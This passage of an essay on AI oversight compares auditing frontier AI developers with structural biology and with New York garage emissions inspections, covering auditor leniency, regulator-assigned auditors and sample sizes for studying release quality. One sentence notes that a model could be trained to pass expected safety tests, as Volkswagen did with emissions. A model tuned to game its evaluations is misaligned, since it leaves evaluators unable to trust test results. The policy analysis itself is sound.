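Mistakes are also easier to correct in structural biology than in AI. Another laboratory can determine a protein's structure again, and a poor structure does little damage in the meantime. AI developers can often repair a faulty model after release, which makes some haste reasonable, but they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded or undo an attack that the model helped someone carry out.

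### Inspectors can compete too

New York State conducted nearly 7,000 audits of its garages in 2010, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109. About 1.5 percent of facilities lost their licences at least temporarily. Garages that faced more competition were still more lenient. Evidently the threat of punishment was too small, or cheating too hard to detect, to outweigh the value of a loyal customer.

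The garages are a better comparison for AI evaluators than for AI developers, because a garage is a private inspector whom the inspected party chooses and pays. If developers could choose among competing auditors, each auditor would know that a harsh report might send the client elsewhere. The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for external auditors, and its effect could depend heavily on who selects them. A regulator could weaken the incentive to be lenient by assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a common fund.

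AI auditors would have some advantages over garages that test car emissions. There are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could check each audit closely, and a false report about a famous model would attract far more attention than a false pass for an old car. But emissions inspectors know what to measure, while AI evaluators do not yet have tests that reliably identify dangerous capabilities. A developer could also train a model to do well on the tests it expects, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to pass emissions tests.

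The lack of a good measure is also the main obstacle to repeating these studies on AI. Looking for an effect as small as the one Bennett and colleagues found would be hopeless, since even a simple comparison would need about 1.3 million tests in each of two groups. An effect as large as Hill and Stein's would show up with about 32 releases in each group, if the releases were otherwise similar. Frontier developers may produce that many models within a few years, but they have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank's scores that would let an outsider compare how carefully each company prepared each release.
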